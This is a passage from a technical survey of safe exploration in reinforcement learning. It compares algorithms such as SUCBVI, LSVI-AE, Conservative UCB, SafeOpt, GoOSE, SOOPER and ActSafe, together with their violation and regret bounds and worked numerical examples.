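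The paper's algorithm, SUCBVI, adds two kinds of optimism about safety to UCB-VI. It treats a state as safe until the state's whole cost interval is above the limit, and a transition as impossible until it first occurs, so every action counts as safe at first. The paper measures *step-wise violation*, which adds up the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit at each step.

Over T steps in an MDP with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, SUCBVI's total violation is at most of order √(ST) + S²AH², ignoring logarithmic factors. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least a fixed gap, the first term becomes S/gap and the bound hardly grows with T. The paper also proves that any algorithm with reasonably low regret in every MDP must have a violation of order √(ST) in at least one MDP.

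The term S²AH² comes from surprises, which are transitions the agent sees for the first time. There are at most S²AH of them, and each can spoil the rest of an episode. This bound doesn't grow with time, but it can still allow many accidents. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, it allows 8,000 surprises and a violation of order 160,000. Most systems allow far fewer transitions. If each action can lead to at most three states, there are at most 2,400 surprises.

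SUCBVI also ignores costs and maximises reward in any state that it classifies as having no completely safe action. If no action could guarantee that a car would avoid a crash, SUCBVI would do nothing to make a crash less likely.

### Aggressive exploration

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2023) extends double optimism to MDPs with too many states to list, by describing each state-action pair with d numerical features. Earlier methods for this setting required the agent to know either a safe action in every state or a set of transitions that are all safe. This method needs neither, and it allows the cost to be a smooth non-linear function of the features, whereas earlier methods required a linear one.

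Their algorithm, LSVI-AE, scores each action by its optimistic future reward minus a penalty, which is a weight multiplied by the action's optimistic estimate of excess cost. The weight is at least k in episode k, and every violation raises it. Safe steps never lower it, though they can in the usual primal-dual methods. At first, the weight is small and uncertain costs look low, so the agent tries many actions that may turn out to be unsafe. Wei and colleagues call this *aggressive exploration* and argue that early risks make most later episodes safer. Over K episodes, regret and violation both grow like √K, which matches their lower bounds.

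One test of LSVI-AE used Frozen Lake, a 10 × 10 grid in which an agent must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The agent slips sideways on 10% of its moves, and training lasts 1,000 episodes of 15 steps. LSVI-AE earned about as much reward as an algorithm that ignored the constraint and incurred much less constraint cost, while a primal-dual method learned little.

However, Wei and colleagues assume that every state has at least one safe action, though the agent doesn't know which. This excludes potentially unsafe states, such as a car going too fast to brake in time. The agent always has a safe way to continue after a mistake, which makes the problem considerably easier.

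*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its algorithm, SVAE, requires only that a safe policy exists from the initial state. SVAE also allows costs that depend on the action, whereas costs in SUCBVI depend only on the state. If every unsafe action exceeds the limit by a fixed gap, the total violation again grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes.

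Zuo and colleagues also estimate how many trials it takes to identify an unsafe action. If the action's own cost is above the limit, it takes about 1/gap² trials, as in a bandit. If the action is unsafe because it may lead to a dead end, a state with no safe action, the agent has to reach that state and learn that every action there is unsafe. The number of trials is then the sum of the trials needed for each of those actions, divided by the probability of reaching the dead end. If there are several possible dead ends, the easiest one to identify determines the number.

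Suppose an unsafe action has a cost gap of 0.2. Identifying it takes about 25 trials, ignoring constants and logarithms. Suppose also that a harmless-looking action has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a state with four such unsafe actions. Identifying the harmless-looking action as unsafe then takes about 4 × 25 × 1,000, or 100,000, trials. Zuo and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in a family of tree-shaped problems. A large cost gap is therefore not enough for fast learning if the learner rarely reaches the dangerous state.

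Safety constraints can also make part of the learning easier. Avoiding unsafe actions may remove random branches from the environment, so the remaining policies' rewards vary less and the agent needs less data to compare them. If the total reward of every safe policy is completely predictable, SVAE's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. The agent must still learn which actions are unsafe, and Zuo and colleagues prove that the regret from doing so remains.

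The table compares the assumptions and guarantees of these algorithms, none of which requires a known safe action or policy. The violation bounds leave out constants, logarithmic factors and terms that don't grow with time. K is the number of arms in the first row and the number of episodes in the others.

| Work | Setting | What must exist | Total violation without a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | K separate arms | a safe arm | √(KT) |
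| Gangrade and colleagues | d continuous doses | a safe combination | d√T |
| *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* | finite MDP, costs depend on states | a safe policy from the start | √(ST) |
| Wei and colleagues | MDP with d features, linear costs | a safe action in every state | H√(dK) |
| Zuo and colleagues | finite MDP, costs depend on states and actions | a safe policy from the start | H√(SAK) |

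### When one violation is too many

All these bounds limit the total violation, so they don't help if a single violation is fatal. A doubly optimistic algorithm tries every arm at least once and treats unseen dangers as absent, so it can enter Hell as easily as UCB can. If the first play of C is fatal, the agent never gets the 1,850 plays that would have been enough to identify C as unsafe.

Rare fatal outcomes are a problem for an agent that learns about deaths only by counting them, even if the agent itself survives. Suppose an action kills someone in one play out of 100 and the limit is one death in 1,000 plays. The simple confidence interval typically would not rule this action out within 10,000 rounds. The sharper interval that Chen and colleagues use would rule it out after about 1,100 plays, by which time about 11 people would have died. If each death were the agent's own, its chance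 of surviving long enough to rule the action out would be less than one in 80,000.

Double optimism is better suited to harms that are mild and spread over many people. In the clinical trials that Chen and colleagues had in mind, it may be acceptable for a few patients to have somewhat more nausea than the limit allows while researchers look for a good drug, but a series of deaths would not be acceptable.

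Zero violation, which Gangrade and Saligrama call *hard enforcement*, is possible only if the learner already knows a safe action, because otherwise it cannot be sure that its first action is safe.

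## How much does a known safe policy help?

Knowing a safe policy is not quite enough for safe exploration. The policy also needs some slack, meaning a margin between its cost and the limit, because the agent's experiments use up that margin.

### Mixing a risky action with a safe one

Suppose the agent in the three-arm example knows that arm A costs 0.05 on average and that the limit is 0.10. About B, it knows only that no arm can cost more than 1. It can still try B by drawing lots in each round, playing B with probability p and A otherwise. The expected cost of a round is then at most

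*p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.05*

This is within the limit as long as p is at most 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, so the agent can try B in one round out of 19, whatever B's cost is. In general, the highest allowed probability is A's slack divided by the difference between the worst possible cost and A's cost.

This works only if the limit applies to the lottery's expected cost, as in a constrained MDP, and not to every play separately.

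When B makes up 5.3% of plays, each trial of B comes with 18 plays of A on average. Each play of A earns 0.2 less reward than B, so the lost reward is 3.6 per trial of B. This loss grows as A's cost gets closer to the limit.

| A's mean cost | Slack | Highest probability of trying B | Plays of A per trial | Reward lost per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 0.050 | 5.3% | 18 | 3.6 |
| 0.075 | 0.025 | 2.7% | 36 | 7.2 |
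| 0.090 | 0.010 | 1.1% | 90 | 18 |
| 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.11% | 900 | 180 |

Halving the slack doubles the price, and with no slack the agent can never try B at all.

The agent can play B more often as it learns about B's cost. When the upper end of B's cost interval is u, the agent can play B with probability 0.05/(u − 0.05). In a run of a million rounds, about 5,600 plays of B typically bring u down to 0.15, and the agent can then play B half the time. Proving that B is safe on its own takes about 69,000 plays, so the agent gets much of the benefit of B long before it has that proof.

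In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into an algorithm for agents that pursue several goals at once. At the start of each episode, the agent chooses at random between the known safe policy and a new candidate policy. The probability of choosing the new policy starts at the value given by the formula above and rises as the pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls. Their bound on how far the final policy is from the best one contains the factor (worst possible cost / slack)². This factor is 400 for arm A's slack of 0.05 and 10,000 for a slack of 0.01.

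### Saving up for experiments

An agent can also spread the risk over time by building up a surplus of reward with the safe arm and using it to cover losses from trying other arms. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) studied this using the example of a fictional company that wants to test new versions of its web page but can never afford to fall more than 10% behind its usual revenue. The limit applies to reward, with no separate cost signal.

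Suppose the usual page earns 0.5 per round, so the company needs an average of 0.45. Each round with the usual page adds 0.05 to the surplus, and each round with a page that earns nothing uses up 0.45. The company therefore needs nine rounds with the usual page to build enough surplus to try a worthless page once.

The simplest method, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, plays the usual page until the surplus could cover everything UCB might lose in the rest of the run, then switches to UCB permanently. This multiplies the worst-case regret by about 1/(αμ₀), where α is the fraction of revenue the company can afford to lose and μ₀ is the usual page's reward. With α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5, the factor is 20.

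Their better method, Conservative UCB, starts exploring sooner. In each round it finds the arm that UCB would play and pessimistically estimates what the surplus would be after playing it. It plays that arm if the estimate is not negative, and the usual page otherwise. With high probability, the company is never more than 10% behind in expected revenue. For n rounds and K alternative pages, the regret is at most of order √(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀), where L is a logarithmic term. The first term is roughly the regret of UCB without any constraint. The second is the extra regret from the safety constraint, which grows only logarithmically with n.

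The product αμ₀ is the slack in this problem, so the regret added by the limit again grows like one over the slack. Wu and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that respects the limit, there is a set of page rewards on which its regret is at least of order K/(αμ₀), even if the company checks its revenue only at the end. If the company can afford to lose only a fixed sum in total, it can make only a fixed number of bad trials, however long the run is.

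In the paper's simulations, the usual arm earned 0.5, one alternative earned 0.6 and three earned 0.4. With α = 0.1, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as plain UCB. The proven regret bound is much looser than these results suggest. With the paper's simplest confidence interval, the bound is about 41,000 after a million rounds, compared with a regret of 100,000 for always playing the usual arm. After 10,000 rounds, the bound is more than 20,000, although always playing the usual arm would give a regret of only 1,000.

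The surplus is a net total, so good rounds offset bad ones. After 9,000 rounds with the usual page, the company could show a worthless page 1,000 times in a row without breaking the limit. This may be acceptable for revenue, but in a hospital, good outcomes for earlier patients do not make up for harm to later ones.

Saving up is also less reliable in an MDP. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that going back to the safe policy may not rebuild the surplus, because exploration may have led the agent to a state where even the safe policy does badly. Their algorithm for environments that never reset requires that every policy eventually gets from any state to any other, which rules out traps. If the environment resets after each episode, the safe policy always starts from the same place and the bandit argument works again.

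### Zero violation in constrained MDPs

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* gives an algorithm for small constrained MDPs that reset, where the agent knows a strictly safe policy and that policy's expected cost. The agent runs this policy until even a pessimistic estimate of its cost lies below the midpoint between the true cost and the limit. From then on, it picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. With high probability, every policy it runs is safe, and its regret over K episodes grows like √K.

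The proof uses the mixing argument. The best policy may fail the pessimistic test for a long time, but a mixture of the best policy and the safe one passes it. This mixture earns less than the best policy, so the algorithm increases its optimism about reward until the mixture's estimated reward is at least the best policy's true reward. The extra optimism is inversely proportional to the slack, and it makes the agent spend more time on policies that earn less than it estimated. As a result, the main term of the regret is of order (H³/slack)·√(S³AK) for S states, A actions and H steps per episode.

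The initial phase can also be long. For a slack of at most 1, the agent may need to run the safe policy for about H⁴S³A/slack² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and a slack of 1, that is 640 million episodes. Such bounds usually far overestimate actual running times, but they show which quantities matter.

The same paper also covers an agent that does not know a strictly safe policy but knows that one exists and what its cost is. The algorithm tightens the cost limit by an amount that shrinks over time, and it raises a penalty on cost whenever the agent exceeds the tightened limit. The agent breaks the original limit in some early episodes, but its total violation stays below a constant however long it runs. Episodes under the limit offset episodes over it in this total, so the guarantee does not prevent harm in the early episodes. Without the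 known policy, the agent can still keep its regret at about √K, but it is no longer guaranteed to be safe from the first episode.

### How often the agent needs the safe policy

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extends the zero-violation guarantee to environments that have too many states to list and are described with d numerical features instead. The safety limit applies to the expected total over an episode. A drone, for example, may use a lot of energy for a moment but must not drain its battery.

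In the bandit version of their method, the agent runs the safe policy only when it is too uncertain about that policy. The agent already knows the policy is safe, but the algorithm searches for policies it can certify as safe from its data, and if it has too little data to certify even the safe policy, it may find none. Once the agent has enough data about the safe policy, that policy and mixtures close to it pass the pessimistic test, so the search always succeeds.

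Each run of the safe policy also reduces the uncertainty that made the run necessary. Kitamura and colleagues use this to prove that the agent is too uncertain in at most about d³H⁴·ln(KH/δ)/slack² of K episodes, where δ is the tolerated chance of failure. The MDP version applies the rule indirectly, by searching for a weight on safety that makes its exploratory policy pass the test. If even a very large weight fails, it runs the safe policy.

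Because growth is logarithmic, the agent runs the safe policy fewer than twice as many times in a billion episodes as in a million. The number may still be large, since d³H⁴ is 160 million for 10 features and 20 steps. This number also counts only the episodes in which the agent runs the safe policy unchanged. In the others, it may follow a very cautious policy that resembles the safe one.

The regret has one term proportional to 1/slack² that hardly grows with K, and another proportional to √K/slack. The first term is unavoidable, according to a lower bound for bandits that Kitamura and colleagues cite. Nobody knows whether the second term needs its 1/slack factor, although every existing method of this kind has it. Their algorithm never violated the constraint in several small simulated environments, but an earlier method for the same setting did. The algorithm handles only one constraint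 and requires every episode to start from the same state.

### What "nearly no" additional cost depends on

Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) make the most optimistic claim about known safe policies in the title of their paper, *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*. In reward-free learning, the agent first explores without any reward, then receives a goal and must find a good policy for it from the data it already has. Huang and colleagues add a safety limit to both phases. They prove that their method, SWEET, has a high probability of never violating the limit during exploration, and that it needs at most a constant factor more episodes than the best unconstrained methods.

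SWEET starts from a safe baseline policy. Once it has enough data about the baseline, it selects the policy with the most uncertain outcome among those it can certify as safe, and follows it with a few random actions added. These actions can raise the expected cost, so SWEET reserves part of the cost limit for them. For example, if the total cost of an episode is at most 1, acting randomly with probability 1% at each of two steps raises the expected cost by at most 0.02.

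Safe exploration can even teach the agent about unsafe policies. Under SWEET's uncertainty measure, a mixture that follows an unsafe policy 5% of the time and the baseline otherwise is at least 5% as uncertain as the unsafe policy. If that mixture is safe, and every safe mixture has an uncertainty below 0.001, the unsafe policy's uncertainty is below 0.02. This helps explain how the agent can prepare for a different safety limit in the second phase.

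The words "nearly no" depend on several conditions:

- The agent knows the baseline and a lower bound on its slack. The random actions must use up less than this slack, so an agent with little slack can add very few of them.
- Every limit, in either phase, must leave at least a fixed minimum of slack for some policy. With less slack, a safe mixture can contain only a smaller share of a risky policy, so the agent has to reduce its uncertainty further to learn as much. "Constant factors" should therefore not be read as "small for any slack".
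- The agent knows the cost of every action in every state, and is uncertain only about where its actions lead. In the three-arm example, such an agent would see the whole cost column in advance and have nothing left to learn about safety.
- The comparison is with unconstrained reward-free learning, which is already expensive because it must prepare for every possible goal. An agent with a single goal can usually ignore much of its environment, so matching the reward-free cost says less about that agent.

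The claim seems correct under these conditions, but it shows only that safe exploration can be easy when the agent knows what is dangerous and starts with a reliable policy.

### Filters that replace unsafe actions

The methods so far choose a whole policy before an episode begins. A *safety filter*, like the safeguard that Zhao and colleagues used on Safety Gym, works during the episode and replaces any proposed action that could make failure unavoidable. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that filtering need not prevent the agent from learning the best policy, a worry some researchers have raised.

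They require the probability of failure to be exactly zero. Their safe set is the largest set of states in which the agent can remain forever without failing. A *perfect filter* replaces an action only if the action could take the agent out of this set. With such a filter, the agent never fails during training, and any learning algorithm that converges in ordinary MDPs of the same type also converges here. The learned policy, used with the filter, can come as close as desired to the best safe policy.

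The filter never changes a safe action, so every safe policy is still available to the agent. It also turns every unsafe policy into a safe one. The best policy with the filter therefore earns exactly as much as the best safe policy without it.

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every episode starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment does not change over time. A perfect filter already solves most of the safe exploration problem. In the three-arm example, it would have to block C before anyone had played it. If the harm is an injury that happens by chance, no filter could meet the requirement of zero failures, because even A injures someone in one play out of 20. The theorem also covers only final performance and gives no limit on how long learning takes.

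A perfect filter is unattainable for most robots, so Oh and colleagues tested two approximate ones on Safety-Gymnasium. A simulated car had to either reach a goal among four pillars or drive round a circle inside a square wall. Both filters used an emergency policy trained with a simulator. One relied on a learned estimate of whether a state was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the emergency policy, and allowed the action only if the car reached a state known to be safe, such as a standstill.

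The simulating filter had no violations with any of five seeds, over 100,000 training steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circling task. The filter that used the learned estimate let some violations through, but fewer than either CPO or SAC with early termination. Both filtered agents earned final rewards at least as high as those of the unfiltered agents. On the circling task, the simulating filter also sped up learning, probably because the car spent less time driving into walls.

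These results support the theorem, but as in Zhao and colleagues' test, the zero violations depend on a simulator that can predict each action's effect. The trial and error needed for the emergency policy also took place in simulation.

### SOOPER: handing over before the budget runs out

SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, needs a cautious policy to start, but not a perfect filter. The policy may come from old data or an imperfect simulator. SOOPER also learns a model of the environment and estimates the model's errors.

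SOOPER tracks the cost so far in each episode. Before each action, it adds to this total a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over. Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost so far is 15. Ignoring discounting, the agent may take an action if the pessimistic estimate is 8, but the cautious policy takes over if the estimate is 12.

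SOOPER trains its exploratory policy inside the learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the agent would hand control to the cautious policy. The agent then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the cautious policy would earn from that point, so it learns to keep control whenever it can safely earn more by itself. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect data that will make later estimates less pessimistic. SOOPER pursues the reward while it explores, unlike methods that finish exploring first.

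The paper proves that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, and that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proof assumes smooth dynamics with known smoothness constants, random noise of a known type and reliable error estimates. It also assumes that the cautious policy has an expected cost no higher than the optimal policy's *from every state*, which is a much stronger condition than being safe from the usual starting point. For example, a policy that drives safely at 50 km/h may be unable to recover a car that is already skidding at 120 km/h.

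The practical version uses neural networks, whose error estimates lack such guarantees, but it worked well in tests. The researchers trained cautious policies in simulations with slightly wrong physics, then continued training with the correct physics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout on all five tasks, and its reward roughly matched or exceeded that of every other method that did so. It also succeeded on a task with camera images and on a Safety Gym task for which the cautious policy came from two million recorded steps.

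The hardware test is particularly relevant because most evidence about safe exploration comes from simulation. A small remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The cautious policy came from a simulator, and the car then learned on the real track with delays in its steering and sensing. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward while the measured cost stayed within the limit. This shows that the method can work on a real machine, but five runs are too few to show how reliably.

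### Where the safe policy comes from

Many engineered systems already have a working controller, and the agent's job is to improve on it. Huang and colleagues mention rule-based driving and expert-designed settings for mobile networks. In such cases, it is reasonable to assume a known safe policy.

The agent also needs to know the safe policy's slack. Li and colleagues cover an agent that knows a safe policy but not its cost. The agent runs the policy until its average cost is below the limit by a sufficient statistical margin. With a slack of 0.05, costs between 0 and 1, a single constraint and δ = 0.1, this typically takes about 27,000 episodes of a 100,000-episode run. With half the slack, it would take more than the entire run. Rare accidents are even harder to measure. An operator needs about 3,000 accident-free trials to be 95% confident that the accident rate is below one in 1,000,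 and about 3 million for one in a million.

A safe policy may also stop being safe when conditions change. Years of safe driving on dry roads don't show that a controller has any slack on ice. The guarantees above all assume that the starting policy is safe, so they don't cover an agent that is wrong about this.

A known safe policy cannot explain the benchmark results for unmodified algorithms either. Standing still would be fairly safe in many of the tasks, but PPO isn't given this information and has no mechanism for using it. Having a known safe policy does explain why some specially designed algorithms can explore safely, and perhaps why engineers who begin with a working controller have few accidents.

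### Disasters within the limit

Most of the guarantees in this section limit only the expected cost, so a method can meet them and still cause rare disasters, just as it can with a good benchmark average. Oh and colleagues therefore insist on a failure probability of zero.

Mixing makes this problem worse, because the agent deliberately takes small chances on actions that may be terrible. Suppose B is fatal and the agent tries it with the allowed probability of 5.3% per round. The agent is more likely than not to be dead within 13 rounds, and its chance of surviving 100 rounds is about one in 220, even though the expected cost of each lottery is within the limit. In Heaven or Hell, an agent that knew of a harmless third action would soon end up in Hell if it mixed that action with an untested one in this way.

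The calculation went wrong because it treated death as a harm of 1. If a disaster counts as 1,000, the agent may try B only once in about 20,000 rounds. If the possible harm has no upper limit, the allowed probability of trying B is zero, and the safe policy's slack does not help the agent explore. The mixing argument therefore works only if there is a believable maximum for the harm an untested action can do. Without one, the agent needs some evidence about the action before trying it even once.

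## How can an agent judge an action it has never tried?

One way an agent can judge an untried action is by the results of similar actions. A doctor who has found that 10 mg of a drug is well within the safe range has good reason to expect that 10.1 mg is too, even if no patient has taken that dose. Theorists turn this reasoning into a guarantee by assuming a limit on how quickly risk can change as the action changes.

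### The basic certificate

An action's safety margin is the amount by which its risk lies below the limit. Suppose the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance between two actions. (Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant.) If a tested action has a margin of at least m, then an action at distance d from it has a margin of at least m − L·d. This is zero or more as long as

*d ≤ m / L*

so every action within m/L of the tested one is safe. With m = 0.4 and L = 2, the radius is 0.2. An action 0.1 away still has a margin of at least 0.2, while one 0.3 away could exceed the limit by 0.2.

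If measurements are noisy, the agent replaces the margin m with the lower end of its confidence interval. If the average margin is 0.4 and the error could be as large as 0.1, the agent uses 0.3 and can certify a radius of only 0.15.

The certificate covers each action separately, whereas mixing a risky policy with a safe one only keeps the average within the limit. It also gives a believable maximum for the harm an untried action can do, which the mixing argument lacked. At distance d, the risk exceeds the limit by at most L·d − m.

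### SafeOpt and the gap it cannot cross

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015, chains such certificates together. It starts from a few actions known to be safe. It models the margin with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar actions tend to have similar values, and computes a confidence interval for each action's margin. It then adds every action it can certify from one already in the safe set. Next it tests an uncertain action in the set, usually near the edge, whose margin might be large enough to certify new ones. It then repeats the process.

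An agent can turn a dial up from 0, where the safety margin is 0.4. The margin falls by 1 per unit, so the dial is safe up to 0.4, but the agent knows only that the margin changes by at most 2 per unit (L ≤ 2). If measurements are exact, testing 0 shows that settings up to 0.2 are safe. The margin at 0.2 is 0.2, so testing there extends the known safe range to 0.3, and testing 0.3 extends it to 0.35. Each test halves the remaining distance to the true edge. If measurements are noisy, the agent needs many more of them near the edge, because showing that a margin of 0.05 is positive takes about 64 times as many measurements as for a margin of 0.4.

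Now suppose the dial is unsafe only between 0.4 and 0.6, like a motor that shakes dangerously at middle speeds. SafeOpt never gets past 0.4, even if the best settings are above 0.6. A correct certificate covers an unbroken interval of safe settings around the tested one. An interval that reached past 0.6 would include the unsafe settings, so even a very narrow unsafe range stops the expansion. With several dials, the certificate covers a ball, and the same argument applies if unsafe settings completely surround the starting region. If there is a safe way round, SafeOpt can follow it in small steps.

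*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) measures regret against the best action that an agent could reach by certificates from its starting set. An agent stuck on the near side of the gap can therefore have zero regret by this measure, however good the actions on the far side are.

### Expanding only where the task needs it

SafeOpt also uses many tests to find the exact edge of the safe set, which is wasteful if the best action lies well inside it. Turchetta and colleagues' algorithm, GoOSE, avoids this by working as an add-on to an ordinary algorithm that ignores safety.

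The ordinary algorithm suggests an action. If GoOSE has already certified that action, the agent takes it. If not, GoOSE tests certified actions that are informative about the suggestion until it either certifies the suggestion or determines that it cannot do so to the required accuracy. If it cannot, it removes the suggestion from the list of options, and the ordinary algorithm suggests another. GoOSE keeps an optimistic set of actions that might still prove safe, so that the ordinary algorithm doesn't suggest actions that have no chance of being certified.

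When actions move the agent between states, GoOSE also requires certified routes to each new state and back, much like Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that a rover can get home. In a simulation with height maps from 16 sites on Mars, a rover had to find safe routes between 64 pairs of points. Compared with an earlier method that explored the whole safe set, GoOSE needed 30% as many measurements to find a first route, and its exploration cost was 13% of the earlier method's. A third method, SEO, had an exploration cost below 1% of the earlier method's, but it is not guaranteed to find a route when one exists.

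GoOSE's worst case is no better than full exploration's, because the task may require the agent to learn about every edge. Like full exploration, GoOSE cannot cross gaps. But it runs fewer tests close to the limit, where a small mistake about L is most likely to cause a violation.

### Actions with nothing in between

For some methods, the agent must know the shape of the set of available actions as well as how quickly risk changes. A set is *star-convex* around a known safe action if the straight line from that action to any other action in the set stays inside the set. The agent can then take a weaker version of any risky action. Suppose the safe action costs 0, cost rises in proportion along the line, the limit is 0.2, and a pessimistic estimate puts the risky action's cost at 0.5. The agent can go 40% of the way towards the risky action without exceeding the limit. The arithmetic is the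 same as for the lottery between a safe and a risky policy, but here the limit holds at every step.

Star-convexity also makes learning stable. If the agent's cost estimates change a little, the set of actions it considers safe changes only a little. In *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found that an earlier proof had overlooked the need for this stability, and they repaired the proof for star-convex sets.

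They also give the example of a car at a junction, which can either wait for traffic to pass or accelerate to merge ahead of it. There is no option in between, so the set of available actions is not star-convex. Suppose these actions run from 0 to 1/3 and from 2/3 to 1, and larger ones earn more. If the estimated safe limit falls from just above 2/3 to just below it, the best choice drops to 1/3. Tiny changes in the estimates can therefore cause large changes in the agent's plans.

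Roknilamouki and colleagues replace star-convexity with two local conditions. The first is that all sufficiently small departures from the known safe action must be available, and the second is that an action close to the cost limit must have slightly weaker versions available. The action set can have any shape elsewhere. The agent first tries random small departures from the safe action, which are safe by the same m/L argument. It then maximises an optimistic estimate of reward among the actions it can certify as safe.

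This agent can jump from waiting to accelerating because the method assumes that cost is a weighted sum of known features. The method also requires a known safe action in every state. Small departures from that action reveal the weights, which apply everywhere. Smoothness alone would not allow the jump. In a simulated merging task, the agent never broke the safety constraint, and with 2,000 initial episodes of small departures, its regret grew more slowly than the number of episodes. However, the constraint it had to learn was to stay in its lane, while a separate, already trained module blocked actions that would cause a collision.

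### ColSafe-MDP: cheaper certificates for states

Gaussian processes get slow as data accumulate, because computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* replaces them with a local average. Its algorithm, ColSafe-MDP, estimates a state's margin by averaging the measurements within a fixed distance λ. Each new measurement takes the same short time to process, however many came before.

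The average has two sources of error. The error from noise shrinks as measurements accumulate. But nearby states may have margins that differ from the state's own by up to L·λ, and more data doesn't reduce that error. The algorithm subtracts both errors from the average before it certifies anything.

The agent knows where each move leads but not which states are safe or rewarding. It first learns which states are safe, travelling only through those already certified as safe. Its target is the certified state with the most uncertain safety margin among those bordering states that might be added to the set. Once its uncertainty is low enough throughout the certified set, it starts maximising reward there. The paper proves that with high probability the agent never enters an unsafe state.

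It also limits the time spent exploring for safety to D × S × N moves, where S is the number of states, D is the longest trip between two certified states and N is the number of measurements needed per state. The paper's test on a 20 × 20 grid used L = 0.08, λ = 1 and a noise level of 0.04. With those values and a target error of 0.10, N is 97. If the longest trip is 38 moves, the limit is about 1.5 million moves. The paper notes that this is a worst case in which every state needs its own N visits, and that exploration is faster in practice because each measurement also reduces uncertainty about neighbouring states. Faster learning shortens exploration, but safety still depends on having the right L.

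On that grid, ColSafe-MDP and SNO-MDP, an older algorithm that uses Gaussian processes, found similar rewards without any violations. The other test used height data from a Martian crater, where about a sixth of the ground was steeper than the 29° limit.

| Result on Mars data | ColSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Violations while exploring | 0 | 1 |
| Time spent exploring for safety | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
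| Certified states | 1,979 | 674 |
| Mean reward of learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |

The number of certified states should be treated with some caution. The paper describes a 40 × 40 map, which has only 1,600 squares, so either the count or the map size must be wrong. The tested version of SNO-MDP is also designed to stop expanding the certified area once its best policy no longer leads out of it, rather than to certify as many states as possible. The saving in computing time is more convincing, although ColSafe-MDP needs more rounds of exploration to achieve it.

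### ActSafe: certificates for whole policies

A robot that moves continuously has too many states to certify one by one, so *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) certifies whole policies. The agent knows how cost depends on states and actions but must learn how its actions move it between states. It keeps a set of models that fit the data so far, and a policy's pessimistic cost is the highest expected cost that any of these models predicts for it.

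In the theoretical version, the agent starts with some safe policies. It certifies a new policy if the pessimistic cost of an already certified policy, plus an allowance for how much the two differ, is within the limit. The allowance accounts for the chance that slightly different actions lead to a different future, and it grows roughly with the square of the episode's length. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each costing at most 1, the noise level is 0.1, and the next state changes by at most one unit per unit change in the action. Two policies whose actions differ by 0.0001 at every step then need an allowance of about 10, which is a large part of the usual limit of 25.

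An agent that pursues only reward may never try policies very different from its first safe ones. ActSafe therefore starts by choosing the certified policy whose outcome is most uncertain under its models. The resulting data narrow the range of plausible models, which lowers the pessimistic costs and allows more policies to be certified. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent switches to maximising reward. As and colleagues prove that every episode is safe with high probability, and that the final policy is close to the best one reachable by a given number of expansions of the safe set. Their bound on the number of episodes contains the episode length to the sixth power, which is 10¹² for 100 steps, so it is too large to indicate how many episodes are needed in practice.

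With Gaussian-process models, ActSafe explored two small tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, without incurring any safety cost. A version that relied on its average model was unsafe, which supports the case for pessimism, though ActSafe earned a lower reward.

For Safety Gym tasks with camera images, As and colleagues used an ensemble of neural networks as the plausible models and dropped the allowance. They also gave every method 200,000 steps of training in which safety didn't count, because an untrained network can't predict what is safe. ActSafe then had far fewer violations than the other methods and earned slightly less reward than the best of them. The warm-up was less than 5% of the data, but it is when an agent has the least experience, so a real robot would need a padded room or a supervisor during it. An ensemble also offers weaker protection than a proof, since all its networks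 can be wrong about the same unfamiliar situation.

### Knowing when to do nothing

Smoothness can also help an agent decide when not to act. In Liaw and Plaut's setting, the agent either follows an existing policy or abstains. An input's unfamiliarity is its distance from a fully familiar input. The policy's reward is at most 1, has no lower limit, and changes by at most L per unit of distance. Abstaining earns 0 and teaches the agent nothing.

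One of their two impossibility theorems is that a single careless attempt can have infinite expected regret. The proof uses a reward of 1 − L × distance, so the expected loss from following the policy blindly is at least L times the average distance, minus 1. This loss is infinite if the average distance is infinite.

The other theorem shows that caution also has limits. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, L is 1 and every input is at distance 1,000 from the familiar one. In one world the policy generalises perfectly and earns 1 every round, and in the other it earns −999 every round. An agent that tries it even once loses at least 999 in the bad world, while an agent that never tries it misses 1,000 in the good one. If the two worlds are equally likely, every strategy has an expected regret of about 500 or more, so in at least one world its regret averages at least about half a point per round.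 Smoothness doesn't help because no input is close enough to the familiar one to test safely. The agent faces the same problem as in Heaven or Hell, except that here it can always choose to do nothing.

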